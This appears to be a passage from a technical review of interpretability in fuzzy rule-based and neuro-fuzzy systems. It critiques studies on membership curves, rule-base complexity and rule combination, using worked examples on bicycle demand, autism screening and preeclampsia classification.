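Leaving the curves out of training keeps them from moving. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2025) did this in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* to predict the flow of water in forward osmosis, which draws water through a membrane into a more concentrated solution. They converted laboratory measurements into three quantities, such as the pressure difference across the membrane, and gave each one evenly spaced curves for "low", "medium" and "high". Of the 27 possible rules, they dropped those that contributed less than 1% of the total firing strength, which left 15.

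The rules are of the Takagi-Sugeno type, and training changed only the formulas in their conclusions. The first version had an error of 32%, which further tuning of the formulas reduced to 7.0%, compared with 8.2% for a model whose curves came from clustering. Their absolute errors were practically equal, at 0.486 and 0.49 litres per square metre per hour. Keeping the curves fixed therefore did not reduce accuracy on this dataset, although Khaled and colleagues seem to have chosen the best of 100 settings by its error on the test data.

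They also conclude that the fixed curves are easier to interpret, which is plausible, but some of their figures are poor evidence for it. They report an average overlap score of 0.115 for the fixed curves and 2.610 for the clustered ones, but their formula for this score cannot give a value above 1. They also count 18 rules in the clustering model, but as printed, to one decimal place, only four of them are distinct.

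The fixed curves also have a weakness, because some values hardly fit any of the labels. The standard deviation of each curve is a quarter of the distance to the next centre, so a value halfway between "low" and "medium" belongs to each only to degree 0.14. The words are easy to tell apart partly because the curves overlap so little.

### Correcting the curves during training

Singh and colleagues let the curves move but added penalties to the training error. For two sets of the same gene, with centres m₁ and m₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the penalty is

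α₁(σ₁ − σ₂)² + α₂ / (1 + (m₁ − m₂)²)

The first part of the penalty grows as the widths diverge, which discourages a narrow set inside a wide one. The second part is largest when the centres coincide. Another term rises steeply near 0 and 1, which keeps the centres on the scale. The designer sets the strength of the penalties with α₁ and α₂.

The networks classified 68 of 84 people correctly (81.0%) without penalties, 69 (82.1%) with moderate penalties and 67 (79.8%) with strong ones, so the penalties made no clear difference to accuracy.

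The penalties had a mixed effect on the meaning of the sets. Moderate penalties left two of the three sets for CHRM5 almost identical, and Singh and colleagues propose merging them. This may be because the second part of the formula is nearly flat where two centres almost coincide, so it barely pushes them apart. Strong penalties spread the centres out, but Singh and colleagues judged the resulting sets too ambiguous to mean much.

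Because training moves the curves, they considered words such as "high" and "low" unsuitable for the sets and instead printed conditions such as "LOC730535 is about 0.53", where LOC730535 is a gene. The constraints had made the sets more orderly but had not tied them to the ordinary meaning of any word.

Adding a penalty to the error also means that training can trade one against the other. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* instead handles the two aims in separate steps. Each round of training first fits the constants that serve as the rules' conclusions, then moves the curves to reduce the error, and then corrects the distance between neighbouring curves. The paper's network, X-ANFIS, uses Takagi-Sugeno rules, and the paper leaves Mamdani rules to future work.

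The correction moves only the centres, because training could otherwise separate the sets by narrowing them until they left gaps. Suppose temperature runs from 10 to 40 °C, and "warm" and "hot" have equal widths and centres at 20 and 24 °C. On a scale from 0 to 1, the centres are 0.13 apart. With a target distance of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, one correction moves "warm" down to 18.9 °C and "hot" up to 25.1 °C. The next round of training may move them closer together again to reduce the error.

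The paper compares X-ANFIS with ordinary ANFIS on nine datasets, using five rules each time. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for.

| Dataset | R², ordinary ANFIS | R², X-ANFIS |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Bicycle hires per day | 0.95 | 0.98 |
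| Bicycle hires per hour | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Steel industry energy use | 0.35 | 0.34 |

R² fell substantially only on the airfoil noise data. On the other datasets it fell by at most 0.02, and for daily bicycle hires it rose. Combining the penalties in a single weighted sum did much worse. Of 500 versions with different penalty weights on the power plant data, only those with R² below 0.8 reached even half the target distance.

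X-ANFIS also uses a different kind of curve from the ordinary network, so the table does not isolate the effect of the correction. It replaces the ordinary bell curves because they make training unstable when they are narrow, as the size of a training step depends on the inverse cube of the width. In a test with 30 rules, narrow starting curves lowered R² from 0.94 to −3.9, which is far worse than always predicting the average. Designers therefore tend to start with wide curves, which overlap before training begins, and this helps explain why trained sets often overlap. The curves in X-ANFIS have heavier tails and trained equally well from narrow starts.

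The average distance between neighbouring sets rose from between 0.08 and 0.16 to 0.50 on all nine datasets. This sounds like a clear success, but the measure combines two things:

D = √((m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

Two sets with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 are 0.5 apart by this formula, although one lies inside the other. X-ANFIS keeps all centres between 0 and 1, so five of them can be at most 0.25 apart on average. The rest of the reported distance must come from differences in width, which do not give a reader separate words. The paper reports that 50 rules leave too little room to keep the sets distinct without losing coverage or coherent meaning.

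None of the three experiments used labels in the rules' conclusions, so they did not test whether training changes what the output labels of a Mamdani rule mean. If training moves "high demand" from 100 to 70 hires, a reader who knows exactly what the input labels "warm" and "calm" mean will still expect too many hires.

### Choosing or merging words afterwards

Designers can also repair the sets after training by merging near-duplicates. In the desalination study, the merging threshold barely affected accuracy. But merging does not catch every case of drift. The threshold of 0.65 that Khaled and colleagues settled on would leave "warm" and the moved "hot" separate, because the index for those two sets is 0.47.

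Another option is linguistic approximation, which relabels a trained curve with the word whose usual meaning is closest. The moved curve (14, 24, 34) has a Jaccard index of 0.47 with the original "warm" but only 0.32 with the original "hot", so the hot-and-calm rule becomes "IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN demand is medium". That contradicts the existing rule that warm, calm days bring high demand. A larger vocabulary would help. If it included "a bit hot", defined as (15, 25, 35), that term would match the trained curve with an index of 0.82.

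The designer can use the nearest word in two ways. One is to print it as a label and leave the trained curve unchanged, as Simiński and Wnuk's software does. The predictions then stay the same, but the text is only approximate. The other is to replace the trained curve with the word's own curve, which makes the text accurate but changes the predictions.

Balázs and Kóczy, in *A Stochastic Model for Analyzing the Interpretability-Accuracy Trade-off in Interpretable Fuzzy Systems*, analyse the cost of replacement. They imagine a collection of rule bases written entirely in the user's own words. Training may move away from these by a distance of up to r, and the program then substitutes the nearest one. Let A(r) be the expected accuracy before the substitution and B(r) the expected accuracy after it. For a smaller distance r₁ and a larger one r₂, they prove, within limits, that

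B(r₂) < B(r₁) ≤ A(r₁) < A(r₂)

More freedom in training makes the network more accurate but the readable rules less accurate. A designer who intends to use the readable rules should therefore restrict training from the start. The proof rests on assumptions that Balázs and Kóczy call intuitive. One is that equally accurate models remain equally accurate on average when their numbers change by the same amounts. The proof does not establish how large the losses would be in practice.

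### Whether people mean the same thing by a word

Balázs and Kóczy also object to the usual practice of naming sets by their position after training. The same curve around 24 °C would be called "hot" at a stand whose records stop at 30 °C and "warm" at one whose records go up to 40 °C. They add that even if each word had one fixed curve, two people could understand the rules differently because they use the words differently.

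They propose interviewing each user about words such as "hot" and "cold" and building the fuzzy sets from the answers. Users would not need to know what a fuzzy set is. The interview could also cover modifiers such as "very", so that the program can work out "very hot" and "very cold" without further questions. Modifiers need some care, because moving a curve towards higher temperatures suits "very hot" but not "very cold".

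Balázs and Kóczy only propose this and report no interviews, so their paper is not evidence of how much people disagree about "hot". The size of the disagreement matters because a single curve cannot match two different meanings of the word. For example, if one employee's "hot" is (20, 30, 40) and another's is (26, 36, 46), a 30 °C day is fully hot to the first and hot to degree 0.4 to the second.

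Personal vocabularies would suit a model with one user. In a team, the same rule might be worded differently for two colleagues, or the same sentence might mean something different for each. Balázs and Kóczy also mention the reverse, teaching users what the model's words mean. That would work for a group, but its members would have to learn "hot" as a technical term.

### Whether another sample gives the same rules

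Hüllermeier objects that learned fuzzy sets depend on the sample. Researchers can test this by training a model several times, as Mencar and Castiello did with three learning methods in *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*. Following the standard procedure, they divided a dataset into ten parts and left out a different part each time, so any two models shared eight of their nine training parts. They then scored the similarity of the resulting rule bases from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Half of the score is based on the variables, words and curves, and the other half on the rules, after each is paired with its closest counterpart.

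| Learning method | Beer | Pima | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.902 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| The same tree, simplified | 0.850 | 0.675 | 0.694 |
| FURIA, a rule learner that aims at accuracy | 0.760 | 0.683 | 0.692 |

These numbers are hard to judge on their own because two rules with the same condition and opposite conclusions still count as half similar. Comparing individual models is more informative. The beer models predict a beer's style from properties such as its colour, bitterness and strength. The two most similar decision trees differed only by tiny shifts in their curves. The two least similar had a similarity of 0.736. They had 29 and 24 rules and used different sets of words for three of the four variables.

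Both of these trees had a label "high" for bitterness, but its curve was the triangle (73.5, 102.0, 201.6) in one and (91.7, 145.7, 201.6) in the other. A beer with a bitterness of 102 is fully high in the first model and high to degree 0.19 in the second. The Jaccard index of the two curves is 0.49, about the same as for "warm" and the moved "hot". One tree also had a rule about a strength of "label6", a set with no descriptive name.

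Simplifying the trees made them less stable on all three datasets. Mencar and Castiello suggest that any change has a larger effect in a smaller rule base. If so, shortening a rule base to make it readable may also make its description depend more on the sample.

Someone who wants to know what one model predicts can ignore this if they have that model's curves. It matters more if the stand's owner retrains the model every spring, because what the staff learned about "high" last year may no longer apply. It also matters to anyone who reads the rules as facts about beer. Fixed curves would keep the meanings of the words the same across versions, though the rules could still change. Mencar and Castiello did not test neuro-fuzzy networks, so their scores may not carry over, but gradient descent also fits the curves to the training sample.

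## How the number and length of rules affect clarity

Rules can be hard to read even if every label keeps its ordinary meaning. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2018) point out in their user study, *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, that many studies claim a fuzzy model becomes more interpretable when it has fewer rules. The claim is plausible, but other things also make a rule base hard to read, and most ways of shortening it leave something out.

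### How a complete rule base grows

A complete rule base has one rule for every combination of labels. The bicycle model has two labels for temperature and two for wind, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 rules. If the owner added humidity with the labels "dry" and "humid", each rule would split into two longer ones, giving eight. In general, n inputs with k labels each give kⁿ rules.

| Inputs | Two labels each | Three labels each | Five labels each |
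|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 625 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

At five seconds per rule, a person could read 81 rules in about seven minutes but would need 82 hours to read 59,049. The rules also get longer as inputs are added, because each rule has a condition for every input.

Ten years of daily records at the bicycle stand come to about 3,650 rows, so at least 55,000 of those 59,049 rules would not be the best match for any recorded day.

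### Ways to shorten the rule base, and what they hide

The simplest remedy is to drop inputs, which engineers call feature selection. Gacto and colleagues think that in problems with many inputs, this should take priority over limiting the number of membership functions. Without wind as an input, the bicycle model needs only two rules, and a reader can more easily work out its predictions. But the rules no longer show that wind keeps cyclists at home, and the reader may conclude that wind makes no difference.

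A designer can also keep all the inputs but let each rule mention only some of them. Engineers say the rule has "don't care" conditions for the others. With ten inputs and three labels each, a rule with two conditions covers the same cases as 3⁸ = 6,561 full-length rules. However, readers can easily mistake an omitted input for one that doesn't affect the prediction, when other rules may still use it. In the dyeing example, rule 2 left out the dyeing time, but rule 6 gave a different conclusion for short runs.

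Pruning, which deletes whole rules, is hard to avoid when a program has extracted thousands of them. Ishibuchi, Nojima and Kuwajima (2006), in *Genetic Rule Selection as a Postprocessing Procedure in Fuzzy Data Mining*, consider that many rules very difficult for people to understand. Pruning can also leave some inputs that no rule covers. Deleting the warm-and-windy rule would not change the prediction for 24 °C and 5 km/h, but it is the only rule that fires on a 20 °C day with a 20 km/h wind. Without it, the combined shape has no area and therefore no centroid. The program then has to use a default, such as the middle of the scale, that does not appear in any printed rule.

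A multi-objective search looks for rule bases that are both accurate and simple. It usually finds a range of models, from small ones with large errors to large ones with small errors. According to Galende-Hernández, Sainz-Palmero and Fuente-Aparicio, in *Complexity Reduction and Interpretability Improvement for fuzzy rule systems*, Hisao Ishibuchi and co-workers began in 1995 with a single score that combined accuracy and the number of rules. They split the score into two goals in 1997 and added the length of the rules as a third in 2001. Someone must then choose one model, and Ishibuchi and Nojima (2009) think the user's preference should count in that choice. A user who receives only the chosen model cannot tell that another model, about as good, might have had different rules.

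The last remedy is a hierarchy, in which small rule bases feed into one another. One rule base might combine temperature and wind into "comfort", and the next might combine comfort with the day of the week to predict demand. If each takes two inputs, ten inputs need nine rule bases. With three labels per variable, each has nine rules, for a total of 81 instead of the 59,049 a single rule base would need. The difficulty is interpreting the intermediate variables. A designer who plans the hierarchy can name a variable "comfort", but a variable that a network learns from data has no unit or name, like the features in Hostetter and Chi's image-based rules.

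### Measuring complexity

The usual measures are counts of rules, conditions per rule, labels and inputs. Gacto and colleagues consider the total number of conditions a more complete measure than the number of rules because it reflects both the number and length of the rules. For example, a model with four rules of ten conditions each has as many rules as the bicycle model but five times as many conditions.

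Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, combined several of these counts into one index for classifiers. It is the product of three factors:

- Complexity is the number of classes divided by the total number of conditions in all the rules.
- Coverage is the average degree to which the fuzzy sets cover the range of each input. It is 1 for a strong partition.
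- Partition is the average, over all inputs, of 1 / (number of labels − 1), so it falls as labels are added.

The bicycle classifier has three classes and four rules with two conditions each. Its complexity factor is 3 / (4 × 2) = 3/8 = 0.375. Between 20 and 30 °C its partitions are strong, so coverage is 1, and with two labels per input the partition factor is also 1. The index is therefore 0.375. More labels lower it quickly if the rule base stays complete and the partitions stay strong:

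| Labels per input | Rules | Conditions | Complexity | Partition | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 0.060 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The index is useful for comparing versions of the same model, but it is hard to say what a value of 0.083 means for a reader. Three labels for temperature may well be clearer than two, since people distinguish cool, warm and hot days, yet adding the third label lowers the index by more than three quarters. Like the logical test, the index cannot detect swapped labels.

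Counts also leave out how the system combines its rules, which affects how the rules interact. Galende, Gacto and colleagues knew of no existing measure that took this into account. The four bicycle rules gave 56.8, 64 or 90 hires for the same day, depending on the method of calculation, even though every count stayed the same.

*Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* concludes from a web poll that no single numerical index would be widely accepted. It recommends an index that designers can adapt to each problem and to the user's criteria. That is sensible, but it would make scores from different studies hard to compare.

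### Seventeen rules with nineteen conditions each

The number of rules can be a poor measure of a model's clarity, as a neuro-fuzzy network for autism screening shows. *An intelligent Bayesian hybrid approach to help autism diagnosis* (de Campos Souza, Guimaraes and colleagues, 2021) describes the network, which was trained on data from a mobile app that asks ten screening questions and records facts such as age and country. Even with two labels per input, 19 inputs would give 524,288 combinations, so the network makes its rules from clusters in the data instead. In one experiment it started with 200 rules.

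A selection step cut the number of rules to 17. It repeatedly fits the network's output to resampled versions of the data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero, and keeps the rules whose weights stay nonzero nearly every time. With the remaining rules, the network classified 90.91% of cases correctly. But the penalty only removes whole rules and doesn't shorten the ones that remain. The two rules that de Campos Souza and colleagues print as examples have 19 conditions each. If the other 15 are as long, the rule base has 323 conditions.

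The first of these rules describes a very young girl from the United Kingdom with "yes" on three of the ten questions, and concludes that she has autism. The second describes a very young girl from Spain with "yes" on seven, and concludes that she does not. This would seem backwards to anyone who expects more "yes" scores to point towards autism. The rules differ in seven conditions: four of the questions, jaundice, country, and whether the person had used the app before. A reader cannot tell which of these differences changes the conclusion. A reader could also easily overlook the seventeenth condition, the app's own result, which is suspiciously close to the answer the network is supposed to find.

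The printed rules leave out a random weight between 0 and 1 that the network attaches to each condition. If a child meets a condition to degree a and its weight is w, the network computes w + a − wa, then multiplies the results for all the conditions to get the rule's firing strength. The conditions with the lowest weights matter most. For example, when a = 0.2, a weight of 0 gives 0.2, which greatly reduces the firing strength, while a weight of 0.9 gives 0.92, which hardly changes it.

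De Campos Souza and colleagues suggest shortening the rules for experts by leaving out conditions with weights near 0. By their own formula, this would remove the most influential conditions and keep the ones that hardly matter. The shorter rules would be easier to read, but an expert who relied on them would understand the network less well.

### When the simplest classifier is not the clearest

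Researchers often equate making a model less complex with making it more interpretable. Ishibuchi, Kaisho and Nojima (2009), in *Complexity, interpretability and explanation capability of fuzzy rule-based classifiers*, tested this assumption on very simple artificial classification problems and showed that the least complex classifier is not always the most interpretable. They also distinguished interpretability from explanation capability, which is how well a system can explain a particular result to a user.

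The bicycle stand can illustrate both points. Suppose that warm days are busy, cool and hot days are quiet, and the three labels form a strong partition. The obvious classifier has three rules:

- IF temperature is cool THEN the day is quiet.
- IF temperature is warm THEN the day is busy.
- IF temperature is hot THEN the day is quiet.

A program that minimises complexity could replace the first and third rules with one that has no condition and always fires at 0.5:

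- The day is quiet (weight 0.5).
- IF temperature is warm THEN the day is busy.

Both versions predict a busy day exactly when the temperature is warm to a degree above 0.5, so they always agree. The second has two rules instead of three and one condition instead of three, which raises Nauck's complexity factor from 2/3 to 2. But a reader may wonder how a day can be quiet and busy at once, and needs to know that the strongest rule determines the prediction. Some readers might understand the short version well if it were reworded as "quiet unless warm", though that is no longer a standard fuzzy rule.

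For a day at 35 °C, a user can see from the longer classifier's rules that the prediction was based on the day being hot, while the shorter classifier has only the general rule that days are quiet.

### How much accuracy a short rule base costs

Small rule bases can predict well. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compared methods on ten datasets, and the fuzzy methods needed far fewer rules than the decision trees with sharp thresholds. The table gives averages over the datasets. RIPPER is a rule learner with sharp thresholds, and C4.5 is a decision-tree method like CART.

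| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Total conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic fuzzy classifier | 7.1 | 2.2 | 16 | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 10.4 | 2.3 | 24 | 76.9% |
| FRR | 13.8 | 1.9 | 27 | 81.1% |
| RIPPER | 16.0 | 2.0 | 31 | 76.9% |
| CART | 39.8 | 5.8 | 229 | 81.8% |
| C4.5 | 131.9 | 8.1 | 1,069 | 83.6% |

C4.5 used 40 times as many conditions as FRR and was 2.5 percentage points more accurate. For many purposes, that gain would not justify the extra conditions, though FRR did much worse than C4.5 on some datasets, such as the zoo data.

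The totals also overstate the work of reading the trees for someone interested in a single case. A reader of the CART tree follows one path, with about six conditions on average, while a reader of the FRR rules has to check all 14 rules because any of them might fire most strongly. The fuzzy rule base is much easier to read in full, but the tree may be quicker to use for one prediction.

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rules in their fuzzy tree. Accuracy clearly improved between 5 and 15 rules, then levelled off, and was lower again at 30. They think larger rule bases would only be worthwhile with a better search method or finer fuzzy sets. With this method, limiting the tree to 15 rules therefore sacrifices little accuracy, though limiting it to five makes it noticeably less accurate.

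Rule selection can shrink larger Mamdani models too. Galende-Hernández and colleagues applied it to two neuro-fuzzy networks, NEFPROX and FasArt, on nine datasets. NEFPROX uses evenly spaced labels that all the rules share, while FasArt forms its own fuzzy sets by clustering. A genetic algorithm selects which rules to keep, encoding each candidate rule base as a string of ones and zeros. It starts with all the rules and evaluates 50,000 candidates for low error and a good average on five measures: the number of rules, their similarity, redundant rules, contradictory rules, and gaps in coverage.

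The table shows five of the nine datasets. For each dataset, it lists the model in the middle of the range from most accurate to most interpretable. The errors are mean squared errors on test data.

| Dataset | NEFPROX rules | NEFPROX error | FasArt rules | FasArt error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic strength | 17 → 13 | 3.22 → 3.57 | 49 → 22 | 3.62 → 3.07 |
| Abalone | 272 → 161 | 7.23 → 6.27 | 123 → 80 | 7.68 → 5.90 |
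| Stock prices | 303 → 181 | 2.49 → 2.16 | 102 → 69 | 2.27 → 2.75 |
| Weather in Izmir | 500 → 363 | 13.84 → 13.00 | 222 → 124 | 16.56 → 17.40 |
| Mortgage | 170 → 83 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 53 → 39 | 1.26 → 1.22 |

Deleting rules lowered NEFPROX's error on six of the nine datasets, left it unchanged on one and raised it on two. It lowered FasArt's error on four and raised it on five. Neither change was statistically significant, so on the whole the deleted rules had contributed nothing useful. Some had done harm, since deleting rules lowered even NEFPROX's training error on the mortgage data.

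Halving the number of rules can still leave many to read. The mortgage data has 15 inputs, so if each of the 83 remaining rules mentions them all, a reader faces more than 1,200 conditions. FasArt needed only 39 rules, but each rule can have its own fuzzy sets. Over 16 variables, including the output, that could mean 624 different fuzzy sets, compared with 80 for NEFPROX, so the model with fewer rules may give the reader far more terms to learn.

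The combined score sometimes gave odd results as well. The most accurate FasArt model for the mortgage data had 41 rules instead of 53 and a slightly lower error, but its interpretability score was three times worse. This was apparently because coverage fell from 99.9% to 98.1%, and coverage counted as much as the number of rules in the score.

### Miller's "seven plus or minus two"

Writers on fuzzy systems often cite the psychologist George Miller when arguing for a limit on the number of labels, conditions or rules. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), Miller reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard one tone at a time and had to identify it from a set. They made few mistakes when the set had up to about six tones, and more when it was larger. In the other, people heard a list of digits or words and could immediately repeat about seven items. Miller suspected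 that the similarity between the two numbers was a coincidence.

The experiments with tones suggest that the owner of the bicycle stand could not apply twelve labels reliably if he or she judged the temperature by stepping outside. But the limit applies to judging a single quality without any aid, so someone with a thermometer and a list of the curves could use all twelve.

Neither experiment supports a limit of seven, or nine, rules. Someone reading a printed rule base can look back at it instead of remembering it. A rule is also not a single item like a digit, since even a short bicycle rule contains three labels, and each autism rule contains 19 conditions. Miller also stressed that people can remember more by grouping items into familiar chunks. One person learned to repeat about 40 binary digits by recoding them in groups. Similarly, someone who knows the bicycle trade might remember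 all four rules as "heat and wind both put people off", while a newcomer would have to learn them one by one. Nine rules for two inputs also fit into a three-by-three grid, where a person can look up each rule by row and column.

Memory matters more when people work out a prediction in their heads. Later estimates of its limit are lower than Miller's. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that people can hold about four chunks when they cannot group or rehearse them. For 24 °C and 5 km/h, a reader of the bicycle rules must work out four membership degrees and then four firing strengths before combining the conclusions.

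## What happens to clarity when several rules apply at once

The four bicycle rules don't specify how the model combines their conclusions, and the method can change the prediction. At 24 °C and 5 km/h, the strongest rule is the warm-and-calm one, which fires at 0.6 and concludes that demand is high. Alone, it would predict 81.4 hires, the centroid of its clipped shape. With all four rules, the model predicts 56.8 hires, which is medium to degree 0.86 and high only to degree 0.14.

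Other ways of combining the same four rules give other answers for the same day:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Strongest rule alone, centroid of its clipped shape | 81.4 hires |
| All four clipped shapes overlaid, centroid | 56.8 hires |
| All four clipped shapes overlaid, middle of the highest plateau | 90 hires |
| Label centres averaged by firing strength | 61.7 hires |
| The same average, but AND multiplies the degrees | 67.5 hires |
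| Label of the strongest rule | "high" |

The printed rules alone do not determine the prediction. Alonso and colleagues describe a fuzzy model as having two levels. The upper level contains the rules and their words, and the lower level contains the membership functions and combination methods. The lower level determines what the model does, so a reader needs it as well as the rules.

Even someone who knows the method may find it hard to say which rule is responsible for the result. With all its rules, the model predicts 56.8 hires. Removing the hot-and-calm rule raises the prediction to 60.1, removing the hot-and-windy rule raises it to 58.8, and removing the warm-and-windy rule leaves it at 56.8. These separate effects add up to only 5.3 hires, but removing all three rules together raises the prediction by 24.6, to 81.4. Their shapes cover much of the same range, so when one rule is removed,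 the others make up for most of its effect.

Classifiers have the same problem in a simpler form. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues distinguish "sufficient" rules, where the strongest rule alone decides the class, from "additive" rules, where each class receives the sum of its rules' firing strengths. In the bicycle classifier, the warm-and-calm rule supports "busy" at 0.6, while two rules support "ordinary" at 0.4 and 0.25. The classifier labels the day busy if the strongest rule decides, but ordinary if it sums the strengths, by 0.65 to 0.6. If AND multiplies the degrees, both classes have a sum of 0.45, and the classifier needs a tie-breaking convention.

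### Why several rules fire

Several rules can fire at once because neighbouring fuzzy sets overlap. In a strong partition made of triangles, every value belongs to two neighbouring sets unless it lies exactly at a peak. A complete rule base has a rule for every combination of sets, so with two inputs, up to 2 × 2 = 4 rules fire. With n inputs, up to 2ⁿ rules fire, or 32 for five inputs and 1,024 for ten. If each of the ten inputs lies midway between two peaks and AND takes the minimum, all 1,024 rules fire equally strongly, at 0.5. Learned rule bases are rarely complete, so fewer of their rules usually fire.

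Designers accept this because it makes the output smooth. With the wind at 5 km/h, the bicycle model predicts 56.8 hires at 24 °C, 54.2 at 25 °C and 52.1 at 26 °C, as the hot-and-calm rule gains influence and the warm-and-calm rule loses it. If the model used only the strongest rule, the prediction would drop from about 81 hires to 50 as the temperature passed 25 °C. An owner who adjusts staffing to the forecast would probably prefer the smooth version, even though its predictions don't come from a single rule.

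### What a single winner gives up

A classifier that lets the strongest rule decide is much easier to follow. In the bicycle classifier, the warm-and-calm rule is the strongest whenever the day is more warm than hot and more calm than windy, which means below 25 °C and below 10 km/h. The whole classifier therefore reduces to a small table:

| | Below 10 km/h | Above 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 °C | busy | ordinary |
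| Above 25 °C | ordinary | quiet |

Anyone can use this table without computing a membership degree. But, like the bank's decision on loans, it has sharp thresholds, so a day at 24.9 °C gets a different class from one at 25.1 °C.

The shortcut works because the partitions are strong, the rule base is complete and the rules have no weights. Otherwise, the boundaries can be harder to describe. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues calculated how many sharp rules could be needed to reproduce N fuzzy rules when the strongest rule determines the output. In the worst case, every possible group of rules fires together somewhere, and each rule in the group can be the strongest there. This would require N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ sharp rules, or 192 for six fuzzy rules and 5,120 for ten, though the researchers expect far fewer in practice. Between 20 and 30 °C, for example, the bicycle rules form only one group, so four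 sharp rules are enough.

Rule weights can also make it hard to see which rule decides a prediction. Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026) note in *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* that fuzzy classifiers usually follow the best-matching rule, and that using several rules makes the decision harder to interpret. Their classifier, which they applied to stroke patients' comments on their exercises, follows one rule but first multiplies each rule's firing strength by a "dominance score". The score reflects how strongly the rule fires on training cases of its class, both on its own and relative to the other rules. In one of their rule bases, the scores range from 0.04 to 0.54. A rule with a score of 0.54 that fires at 0.2 gets 0.108 and beats a rule with a score of 0.07 that fires at full strength. They print the scores next to the rules, but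 a reader who ignored them could easily pick the wrong rule.

### Six rules for preeclampsia

Rules that are easy to read one by one can be hard to reconcile, as a medical example shows. *An Explainable Fuzzy Framework for Assessing Preeclampsia Classification* (Salinas, Velandia and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. The data covered 574 women, 72 with the condition. A fuzzy decision tree produced 76 rules (82 by another count in the same paper), and an evolutionary algorithm cut them to six. The method did not use a neural network.

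| Rule | Mean arterial pressure | Body mass index | Age | Prediction | Probability of preeclampsia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very low | high | – | no preeclampsia | 0.164 |
| 2 | low | low | – | no preeclampsia | 0 |
| 3 | low | – | – | no preeclampsia | 0.001 |
| 4 | high | – | – | preeclampsia | 0.520 |
| 5 | high | very low | low | no preeclampsia | 0.208 |
| 6 | high | medium | low | preeclampsia | 0.664 |

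By the usual counts, this rule base is excellent: it has only six rules and twelve conditions. Its terms are also familiar to any obstetrician, and Salinas and colleagues call rule 4 intuitive and clinically plausible. But the words "IF pressure is high THEN preeclampsia" sound far more certain than the rule's prediction, which favors preeclampsia by only 0.520 to 0.480. That prediction is still informative, since only 12.5% of the women in the data had the condition.

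Rule 5 has the same blood pressure condition plus two more, and it predicts the opposite. As with the dyeing rules, the general rule fires at least as strongly as the narrow one on every case, though most readers would probably take Rule 5 to mean that high pressure points to preeclampsia except in young women with a very low body mass index.

To work out the model's prediction for an invented patient aged 25 with a mean arterial pressure of 120 and a body mass index of 19, a clinician would first need the positions of the labels, which Salinas and colleagues list in a separate table. "High" pressure rises from 0 at 101.09 to 1 at 133.33, so the patient's pressure is high to degree 0.59. Her body mass index is very low to degree 0.57, and her age is low to degree 0.83. Rule 4 therefore fires at 0.59. Rule 5 fires at 0.57 if AND takes the minimum and at 0.28 if it multiplies. No other rule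 fires.

The clinician would then have to find out how the program weighs the two rules against each other. Three common methods give these results:

| Method | AND takes the minimum | AND multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| The rule with the highest firing strength decides | preeclampsia | preeclampsia |
| The same, after multiplying each strength by the probability of the rule's own prediction | no preeclampsia | preeclampsia |
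| Average of the probabilities of preeclampsia, weighted by firing strength | 0.37, no preeclampsia | 0.42, no preeclampsia |

Salinas and colleagues do not make clear which combination of methods they use, and half the combinations classify the patient as ill. In one passage, they combine the rules' outputs with an operator such as the minimum, while a figure caption gives "OR, SUM" as examples. They then use either the centroid or the bisector, the line that divides the shape into two equal areas. In *SK-MOEFS*, Gallo, Ferrari and colleagues (2020) describe the software library behind the classifier but refer readers to another publication for details of how the rules produce an output. A determined clinician could probably find out which combination applies by reading the program's code.

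Salinas and colleagues work through the cases of two real patients with preeclampsia. The model gave one a score of 0.59 and classified her correctly. It gave the other 0.41 and missed her condition, because the rules about high pressure did not contribute enough. A doctor would most want to know why in a case like this. The explanation that "the combined influence was not sufficient" is true, but the doctor could not have reached it from the six rules. Salinas and colleagues say that the rules let healthcare professionals trace predictions, but they report no test in which any professionals tried.

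Shortening the rule base may have caused the conflict between rules 4 and 5. Gallo and colleagues explain that each original rule is a complete path through the decision tree. A path that ended at "pressure is high" could not also continue to body mass index and age, so the two rules could not both have come from the tree in their present form. But the evolutionary algorithm can delete single conditions as well as whole rules. Rule 4 probably had more conditions at first and applied to fewer women, until the algorithm simplified it by removing the conditions that kept it separate from rule 5.

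Some overlap is harmless. Rules 2 and 3 also fire together, but both predict no preeclampsia with near certainty, so it hardly matters how the program combines them. Deleting rules until none overlap wouldn't help, because it can leave some patients with no rule that applies to them. The six rules already have this problem: none fired for ten women in a second dataset, so they received no prediction. Salinas and colleagues regard this as appropriate caution.

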